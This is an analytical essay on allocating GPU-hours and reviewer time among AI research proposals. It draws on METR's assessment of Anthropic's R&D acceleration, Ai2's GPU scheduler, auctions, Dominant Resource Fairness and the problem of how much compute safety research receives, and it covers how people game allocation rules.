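| Proposal | Fees this quarter | Expected fees next quarter | Saved by waiting | Lost over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large training run | 60.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 13.0 |
| B: red-teaming sweep | 27.7 | 35.1 | −7.4 | 26.0 |
| C: interpretability replication | 25.4 | 19.2 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
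| E: monitor benchmark | 33.2 | 20.5 | 12.7 | 19.5 |

Proposal A should wait until compute is less scarce. Proposal B should run now because it depends on reviewer time, which will soon be scarcer. Proposal E would also be easier to run later, but it is too urgent to postpone.

The team should run C this quarter unless another proposal could make better use of the capacity. These figures favor delaying it too, but B and E leave 22 thousand GPU-hours and 25 reviewer hours unused, which is enough for C. If every compute-heavy project waited, this quarter's GPUs would sit idle and today's price would prove too high. A solver avoids this by planning both quarters together, subject to four limits.

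The team can also move parts of projects. B, C and E leave 10 reviewer hours unused, and those hours don't carry over to next quarter. A senior researcher could use some of them to check A's design now, so that the check doesn't take up review time after the cluster arrives.

Forecasts for compute depend on how far ahead the team is planning. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's building plans to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the largest labs. Over a few years, though, Epoch AI expects those labs may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute. Their growth would then depend more on how fast the world makes chips, and could slow. A research team inside such a lab might reasonably plan for compute to become less scarce at first and scarcer later.

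### Spending on the limit itself

Some proposals, such as a tool that shortens reviews, produce no research of their own but free up the scarce resource. They can go in the same queue, with a value equal to the number of hours they save multiplied by what an hour is worth at the time they save it.

The tool's net benefit depends on when the team builds it. Suppose it takes 10 reviewer hours to specify and test, and then saves a tenth of all reviewer time. This quarter, B, C and E leave exactly 10 hours free, so the team can build the tool without dropping a proposal. Next quarter, with 120 thousand GPU-hours, A, B, C and E would need all 77 reviewer hours, so building the tool then would force the team to drop C and lose 30 points. Once built, the tool frees about 7.7 hours a quarter, worth 7.7 points if the queue has enough small proposals that produce 1 point per reviewer hour. The 10 hours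 should include testing, because faster checking saves nothing if it lets more errors through.

The team can compare purchases of extra capacity in the same way. Starting from the original limits, another 58,000 GPU-hours would cost $174,000 at $3 each and add 60 points, or $2,900 a point. The 38 extra reviewer hours that D needs would cost about $240 a point. A dollar spent on review would therefore add about twelve times as many points, if the team can find qualified people to hire by the hour.

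With 122 thousand GPU-hours and 125 reviewer hours, the team can run all five proposals, worth 190 points in total, and more of either resource adds nothing. The team then needs another proposal worth running, so senior people should spend their spare time writing one.

### When one input can replace another

The five proposals each need fixed amounts of both resources, but real projects can substitute some of one for the other. A researcher can save GPU-hours by thinking harder about which experiment to run, or run a broad sweep and spend less time thinking. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for the output from a given mix of inputs.

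Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, proposes one for AI research and development:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Compute here means chips for experiments, not for the final training run. Labour means effective labour, so it quadruples if AI lets everyone do everything four times as fast. One per cent more labour gives about 0.55 per cent more progress. If labour and compute both quadruple, so does progress.

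Differentiating gives the value of one more unit of each input:

marginal value of compute = 0.45 × (labour/compute)^0.55

marginal value of labour = 0.55 × (compute/labour)^0.45.

If labour quadruples and compute stays the same, a unit of compute is worth 4^0.55, or 2.14 times as much as before. A unit of labour is worth 4^−0.45, or 0.54 times as much. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible:

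| Exponents (labour, compute) | Progress after labour quadruples | Marginal value of compute | Marginal value of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | × 2.64 | × 2.64 | × 0.66 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | × 2.14 | × 2.14 | × 0.54 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | × 1.52 | × 1.52 | × 0.38 |

The exponents strongly affect how much progress speeds up, but in every row compute becomes four times as valuable relative to labour.

Researchers' hours become more valuable, even though a unit of effective labour, such as one more hour of an agent's work, falls to 0.54 times its earlier value. If AI makes a researcher's own hour four times as productive, that hour supplies four units and is worth 4 × 0.54 ≈ 2.14 times as much as before. A GPU-hour's value rises by the same factor, so the exchange rate between the two is unchanged. If review that AI can't speed up entered the formula as a third input with its own exponent, its marginal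 value would also rise in proportion to progress.

The shift towards compute is sharper if labour and compute can't easily replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can, and in Greenblatt's simple formula it is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, quadrupling labour raises the value of compute relative to labour sixteenfold instead of fourfold. It raises progress by a factor of only 1.7, and no amount of extra labour could raise progress by more than a factor of about 2.2. Greenblatt thinks the true relationship is closer to the simple formula, at least for increases of less than thirtyfold.

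There is some evidence on substitution between a related pair of inputs, coding and the rest of a researcher's work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concludes from this that the two kinds of work can partly replace each other. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who divided their time sensibly would at most have doubled their code. An elasticity of substitution of 0.3 would allow an eightfold increase, but only if coding had become about 114 times faster and now took 3.5 per cent of their time, which Kwa finds implausible.

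The same model implies that effective labour rose about 2.8-fold, which Kwa lowers to roughly 2.5-fold to allow for doubts. Lines of code are an unreliable basis for these estimates, because AI may write longer code for the same job and people may be building things they would not have built by hand. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### How far the limits have moved

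The closest outside look at these inputs in a large AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

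The interviews suggest that the scarce resource has changed. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said they could try ten ideas and see what works.

METR nevertheless expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, Barlark reports. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) likewise describes METR as finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year. These statements can be consistent with the researcher's. A company that can keep buying chips may be limited by compute for years and still make progress, but a team with a fixed share of the company's cluster can't buy more, and it may find compute harder to get as other teams find more uses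 for it.

Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

The main published challenge concerns how much credit AI deserves for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that experiment compute is a separate input and that Anthropic had a strong reason to increase it. In Greenblatt's formula, compute becomes more valuable as AI adds labour. If each extra chip costs the same as the last, the company should keep buying until compute has grown by the same factor as labour. Labour and compute then share the credit 55 to 45, so AI's share falls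 from 80 per cent to 44 and extra compute gets 36.

The weak point is the assumption that compute has a constant price. A company that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and customers, so each additional chip may cost more. Suppose the marginal cost rises 2.5-fold every time experiment compute doubles. The best response to a fourfold increase in labour is then to raise compute by only about half, and AI gets about 80 per cent of the credit that the two inputs share. Barlark reports that Tadepalli acknowledges this but thinks METR's figure holds only if the cost rises that steeply.

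Tadepalli's argument is persuasive about Anthropic's incentives, but it doesn't establish how much experiment compute the company actually added. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, and a regular series of such figures would help settle the question. METR attributes most of the speed-up to better models. If Tadepalli is right instead, a team that got the same models but no extra GPU-hours would have seen a much smaller speed-up.

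Estimates of how far effective labour has outgrown compute are even less certain. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made staff about 1.55 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Doubling overall progress would require software to improve two to three times as fast, because software is only one source of better models. Labour is also only one source of better software. If it matters about as much as compute, it would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest discoveries running out, Cotra arrives at a roughly tenfold increase, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally report. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 1.55-fold increase in labour makes compute 1.27 times as valuable at the margin, and a tenfold increase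 makes it 3.5 times as valuable. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

These figures are for capabilities research, and alignment research may use a different mix of inputs. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on several factors, including whether progress depends mainly on compute (low) or labour (high). On that factor, the five safety areas average 8.1 and the five capabilities areas average 4.5.

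| Research area | Score |
|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10.0 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) | 8.1 |
| Interpretability | 7.9 |
| Dangerous capability tests | 7.6 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check) | 6.8 |
| Pre-training methods | 2.1 |

The scores combine one person's judgement, after about a week's work, with ratings from AI models, so only the large differences mean much. They suggest that with cheap labour, a pre-training team will reach its GPU limit well before an alignment theory team does. An organisation that does both kinds of work may therefore need separate prices for each team, unless it can move chips and people freely between them. Outsiders know little about how Anthropic divides its compute between the two kinds of work. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports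 that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

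## How organisations allocate scarce research capacity, and how the rules get gamed

Most of the estimates used to rank research proposals come from people who want their own project to run. They usually know the project's value and resource needs better than anyone else, but they get more resources if they exaggerate the value and understate the needs. An allocation rule therefore has to work even when people adapt to it.

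### How every job at Ai2 became high priority

A recent example comes from *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026 by the infrastructure team of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. About 150 researchers there share thousands of Nvidia GPUs, and at any moment they request two to three times as many as the institute has.

Under the old system, researchers gave each job a priority label and could protect it from preemption, which is when the scheduler stops a running job to make room for a more important one. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once, but it faced no penalty for holding them indefinitely or for using the top label. Eventually every scheduled job had the label HIGH, and jobs with lower labels got no GPU time.

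Researchers also kept idle jobs running so that they would have a machine ready for debugging, because a new job would have waited too long in the queue. Protected jobs stayed on faulty machines too, and on-call engineers spent most of their ticket time negotiating with the owners to shut the jobs down.

All of this made sense for the individual researcher. A team gains by marking its jobs HIGH when everyone else labels honestly, and has to do so to get anything when everyone else marks everything HIGH.

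Ai2 first tried to control the labels more tightly, then gave important projects exclusive use of some GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever their project was between experiments, while other teams waited.

Ai2's current system gives out shares of GPU time. Leadership sets each research programme's share based on its likely impact, before any jobs exist. Managers then divide that share among projects and researchers. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the post about the system, gives an example in which a programme gets 70 per cent of a cluster and one of its projects gets half of that. The project can count on 35 per cent of the cluster however many jobs other teams have queued.

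A job run within a team's budget is guaranteed a minimum running time, after which the scheduler may stop it to let another job run. Jobs outside the budget have no guaranteed minimum. Holding GPUs with an idle job now uses up the team's own budget. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, a 35 per cent share is 58,800 GPU-hours a week, and a job left idle on eight GPUs all week would use 1,344 of them.

In a 30-day trial, teams received 98 per cent of the GPU time they had been promised, and the lowest figure among the 15 team allocations was 90 per cent. The 90th-percentile wait for debugging jobs fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Manual repairs fell by 74 per cent because jobs now leave a faulty machine when their guaranteed time ends.

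Jobs occupied 98 per cent of the available GPU time both before and after the change. A parked job counts as occupying its GPU, so the cluster had looked fully used even when some GPUs were idle. The separate 98 per cent delivery figure confirms that the scheduler follows the managers' shares, but it can't show whether those shares are right.

Some users are worse off. Interactive sessions are now protected for at most eight hours, and large jobs can still wait a long time because the free GPUs are scattered in small groups.

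### What budgets give up

Ai2 budgets GPUs by project because nobody can forecast demand for them accurately without knowing how the experiments will turn out, but people can debate in advance which lines of research matter most. Budgeting by project also leaves far fewer decisions to argue about, since managers set a handful of shares instead of the priority of every job.

The drawback is that the scheduler no longer responds to the value of a single job. Suppose a small programme has a new experiment worth 5 points per thousand GPU-hours, while the weakest job in a large programme is worth 2. Moving a thousand GPU-hours from the large programme to the small one would gain 3 points, but the large programme keeps its share until a manager changes it. Programme heads can also start to exaggerate, because they now have a reason to oversell their programmes when leadership sets the shares.

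Organisations can budget GPUs and still keep them busy. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which trains video-generation models, reserves GPUs for critical work but lets other teams borrow them until the owners want them back. GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Ai2's GPUs were already full of jobs, so it couldn't have gained a similar rise in occupancy. Its problem was which jobs were running.

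Organisations also need a rule for sharing spare capacity. According to NVIDIA, a scheduler that considers only current conditions can let one team run job after job while another with an equal claim waits indefinitely. The company's remedy is to track past use and lower a team's claim on spare GPUs if it has recently used a lot, without changing guaranteed quotas. This suits research, where a team may need few GPUs for two weeks and then many for one large run.

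### What proposers gain by misreporting

In the running example with 62 thousand GPU-hours and ample reviewer time, the team selects D, B, C and E, worth 130 points, if the estimates are honest. Suppose the proposer of A, the large training run, claims it needs 30 thousand GPU-hours instead of 60. A's value per thousand GPU-hours doubles to 2 points, which puts it above C and E. The team selects D, B, A and C, which appear to fit exactly, and expects 154 points. When the GPU-hours run out, A is half finished and the team has 94 points.

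A's proposer still benefits. Next quarter, A needs another 30 thousand GPU-hours to produce its 60 points. The correct rule for unfinished projects ignores the hours already used, so A now has a true score of 2 points per thousand GPU-hours and beats E, whose proposer was honest from the start.

The team should keep ranking unfinished projects this way but penalise the proposer for the overrun, for example by deducting the extra 30 thousand GPU-hours from that group's next allocation. Adjusting each group's forecasts for its past overruns also helps, although a group could forecast its small projects honestly and then understate a big one.

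Exaggerated value is harder to catch because a project's real value may take years to emerge, and often nobody checks. If reviewers assume that everyone exaggerates and halve every estimate, honest proposers lose out and soon start exaggerating too.

People also adapt to whichever resource the rule measures. Ai2 repeats an anecdote from *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) about a search company that offered dedicated machines to jobs with high utilisation. Users put infinite loops in their code to raise their utilisation. The paper also describes a Yahoo cluster with separate limits for the two stages of a data-processing job. One user noticed that the first stage was crowded and rewrote jobs to do all the work in the second.

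If a research team charges its groups for GPU-hours but not for reviewer hours, each group has an incentive to skip the follow-up runs that would separate real effects from noise and leave a senior reviewer to work out which results to believe. Charging for both at roughly their shadow prices removes that incentive.

### Fixed budgets in an artificial currency

When each group has a fixed budget, nobody has to state what a project is worth. A group with 100 tokens to spend on GPU-hours and reviewer hours must give up one of its own projects to run another, so it has a reason to pick the best. Because the tokens have no use outside the organisation, the group can't profit by leaving research undone.

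This fails if the organisation gives extra resources to groups that exceed their allocation. A group that expects extra resources will start too many projects and then point out that stopping them would be wasteful.

Tokens that expire cause a different problem, because groups may waste them just before the deadline. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it. Information technology projects bought in that week also had much lower quality ratings. The Department of Justice, which could carry over unspent money for such projects, had no similar drop in quality. A research group should therefore be able to save tokens from one quarter to the next. But GPU-hours can't be stored, so there would be too few chips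 if every group saved its tokens for the same month. The organisation can limit how many tokens a group may carry over, or let the token price of GPU-hours rise in busy months.

Budgets also don't show which groups have the stronger projects. Each group picks the best of its own projects, so a group with weak projects spends its tokens as readily as one with strong projects.

### Letting groups trade

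Trading can correct part of this. Suppose group X would gain 3 points from another thousand GPU-hours and lose 1 point by giving up two reviewer hours. Group Y would lose 1 point by giving up the GPU-hours and gain 2 from the reviewer hours. If they swap, X gains 2 points overall and Y gains 1, and no manager needs to know these figures.

The best-known trial took place during the development of Cassini, the spacecraft NASA launched to Saturn in 1997. The teams building a spacecraft's instruments compete for mass, electrical power, data capacity and money. Each team has a reason to start with a low estimate and ask for more later, when it would be painful to leave its instrument behind. On Cassini, the teams received fixed allotments and could trade them through an electronic market, the Cassini Resource Exchange. A team whose instrument had become too heavy could buy mass from another that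 was short of money.

*Market-Based Approaches for Controlling Space Mission Costs* (Wessen and Porter, 1998) reports that the total cost of the instruments grew by less than 1 per cent and their total mass fell by about 7 per cent. This is impressive because the cost and mass of space hardware both tend to grow. However, the result comes from a single mission, and the fixed allotments may have contributed as much as the trading.

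Research groups may find trading harder. A kilogram of spare mass is the same whoever uses it, but an hour from a senior interpretability researcher is of little use to a group that needs someone to check a proof. A group with no unmet needs also has no reason to trade away its GPU-hours, even if its own projects are poor and the hours would be far more valuable elsewhere, unless it can exchange them for tokens to use later.

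### Auctions

An auction finds a price for the whole organisation at once. In a clock auction, the organiser announces a price, each group says how much it would buy, and the price rises until total demand fits the supply. The table shows a hypothetical auction for 60,000 GPU-hours, with demand in thousands.

| Price in tokens per thousand GPU-hours | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
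| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 60 |

The price settles at 3 tokens. Group 2 gives up the most, presumably because it has other work that doesn't need GPUs, while group 3 needs its 20 thousand at any of these prices.

Google tried a more elaborate version for its own engineers, described in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009). Teams bid for long-term quotas of bundled resources, such as processors, memory and storage in a particular cluster. Starting prices were higher in busier clusters. In the preliminary results, users moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones, and shortages and surpluses shrank. Some teams paid large premiums to stay where they were because moving their software would have taken too much engineering work, and a central planner would have had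 trouble identifying those teams.

That evidence is about where to run work that Google had mostly already decided to do. It doesn't show that an auction would pick better research.

Auctions are also easier to manipulate when there are few bidders. If group 1 asked for only 15 thousand GPU-hours at a price of 2, total demand would be 60 thousand and the auction would stop at that price. Group 1 would get 10 thousand fewer GPU-hours than at a price of 3, but would pay 30 tokens instead of 75. It gains if it values those 10 thousand GPU-hours at less than 45 tokens. An organisation with three research groups should expect this, but one with hundreds of bidders can mostly ignore it because no single group moves the price much.

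The size of each group's token budget also determines how much weight its preferences get. Leadership still has to set those budgets, and a group with mediocre projects can outbid one with excellent projects if it has more tokens.

### Fair shares of several resources

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed Dominant Resource Fairness, a rule for sharing several resources without prices. A group's dominant resource is the one of which it has the largest share. The rule repeatedly gives the next project to the group with the smallest share of its own dominant resource.

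In the paper's standard example, rescaled to research, two groups, X and Y, share 90 thousand GPU-hours and 180 reviewer hours. Each of X's projects needs 10 thousand GPU-hours and 40 reviewer hours, so its dominant resource is reviewer time. Each of Y's needs 30 thousand GPU-hours and 10 reviewer hours, so its dominant resource is computing. The rule gives X three projects and Y two, so each group gets two-thirds of its dominant resource. If the groups had split both resources in half, X could have finished only two projects and Y only one.

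A group doesn't gain by lying about its needs. If X claimed that each project needed 60 reviewer hours, its recorded share would rise faster, and it would get two projects instead of three. Ghodsi and colleagues prove that lying never helps a group, provided that groups need their resources in fixed proportions. They also built the rule into Mesos, a system for managing computing clusters, where it gave better throughput and fairness than schedulers that hand out fixed-size slots. The rule is still in use. Saturn Cloud's *KAI Scheduler* describes a GPU scheduler that applies it across different teams' queues.

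The proof doesn't cover every kind of gaming. If X registered as two groups, it would get four projects and Y only one. Organisations can prevent this by weighting each programme, as Ai2 does with its shares, instead of treating all groups equally.

The larger drawback of Dominant Resource Fairness for a research queue is that it ignores value. If X's projects are worth 10 points each and Y's are worth 100, the fair allocation is worth 230 points, while giving Y three projects and X none would produce 300. The rule works best inside an organisation that has already decided how much each group matters and wants to stop the groups from inflating their requests.

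### Applications and committees

Public computing facilities can't easily ask a university to bid with tokens, so they usually rely on written applications. The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers, beginning with Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports its first official evaluation, by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said the resource had led to new innovations, products or services.

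These results provide little evidence of how well applications identify the best projects. The survey covered only successful applicants, leaving out people who were rejected or decided not to apply. The evaluation also found that there was enough capacity to meet demand, so there was little need to turn good projects away.

That is changing. Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, now gives start-ups access to the same machines, and the evaluation found signs that capacity was starting to limit demand. Separately, the consultancy Technopolis forecasts that demand for AI computing will grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031. Its starting figure of 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year is equivalent to about four million chips running continuously, so the forecast is more useful for the direction of demand than for its size.

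When demand does exceed supply, applicants to a committee lose nothing by overstating their needs, as with Ai2's labels. Unlike software, a committee can challenge a request, for example by asking for a pilot run or comparing it with similar projects. But committee members' time is scarce too, and reviewers often disagree about the same application.

### Who sets the total for safety research

All of these methods divide a total that somebody has already fixed. In a company that also trains and sells AI models, leadership decides how much computing power safety research gets, and ranking proposals well can't make up for a very small total.

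EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives one of the few published figures on how an AI company divides its research compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent. A few large runs could noticeably change the shares in a single week.

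Doubling the safety share to 12 per cent would take a little over 6 per cent of the compute now used for the company's other research and development. How much more safety research that would produce depends on whether the safety teams are short of GPU-hours.

The ranking rule can't determine how large a share safety research should get. People on a safety team can at least argue about which of two projects would reduce risk more, but a safety study and an experiment that improves next year's product have no agreed common unit, and only the experiment earns the company revenue. This is a good reason to reserve a share for safety in advance, an option Anthropic discusses along with limiting how much compute AI research agents may use.

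Reserving a share of resources for safety work protects it only if the organisation doesn't divert that share to other uses. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised amount and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise also covered only a fixed quantity of compute, which would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips.

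Publishing figures makes such promises easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

It may be easy to verify how much compute a company uses, but it is harder to verify whether the company has labelled it correctly. Dean and Larsen would count a workload as capabilities research if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also helps safety. Suppose 6 per cent of a company's research compute goes to pure safety work and another 10 per cent to work that does both. The company could report a safety share of either 6 or 16 per cent for the same experiments. Once outsiders judge companies by this number, what happened to Ai2's HIGH label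 could also happen to the "safety" label.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that category's compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time, though somebody would still have to recognise it from the description. Dean and Larsen also warn that a company could move work to outside computing that the disclosure doesn't cover. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. That is accurate enough to check a large cut in capabilities research, but a wide margin for a category as small as Anthropic's safety work.

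### The case against formal scoring

Some people would rather give good researchers resources and leave them alone, partly because they think applying takes too much time. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 applications for a single round of health funding. A new application took 38 working days on average, and spending longer on it didn't improve its chances. Proposals inside an organisation can be much shorter, but they also take up researchers' time.

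Scoring may also discourage unusual ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 142 medical researchers to evaluate 15 research proposals, and highly novel proposals received lower scores. Novel ideas may be worse on average, which the study could not rule out because nobody could observe what all of them would have produced. The result should still worry an organisation that wants to find something new.

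*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) offers some evidence for supporting scientists for years at a time and tolerating early failure, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. Scientists funded by the institute produced more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, and also more papers that attracted little notice. The institute chooses its scientists carefully, so some of the difference may reflect who they are, but the pattern is still what one would expect if freedom leads people to take more risks.

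An organisation can keep a ranked queue and still leave room for this by reserving some capacity for work that needs no score. The reserve gives up a smaller share of value than of capacity because it displaces the weakest projects that would otherwise have run. In the running example, a 10 per cent reserve is 6.2 thousand of the 62 thousand GPU-hours. If projects could be part-funded, it would displace part of E, worth 1.2 points per thousand GPU-hours, and lose about 7.4 of the 130 points, or 6 per cent. The unscored work only has to be worth more than that. If projects have to be funded whole, the loss could be much larger, so the reserve suits a queue with many small projects.

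The third argument is that people game any measure that decides who gets resources. The examples from Ai2 and the search company support this, but informal decisions have the same problem, because researchers can win resources through confidence, reputation or a good relationship with the director. Ai2's labels went wrong because people gave up nothing by using them, and researchers also give up almost nothing by talking privately with the director.

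The argument about time is more persuasive, at least for small projects. Suppose careful scoring takes two hours of a senior reviewer's time, each hour is worth 2 points elsewhere, and scoring improves the expected value of the choice by a tenth of the project's value. Scoring is then worthwhile only for projects worth more than 40 points. Of the five proposals, A is well above that threshold and B is right at it. The team would do better to give the groups behind C, D and E a budget and let them choose.
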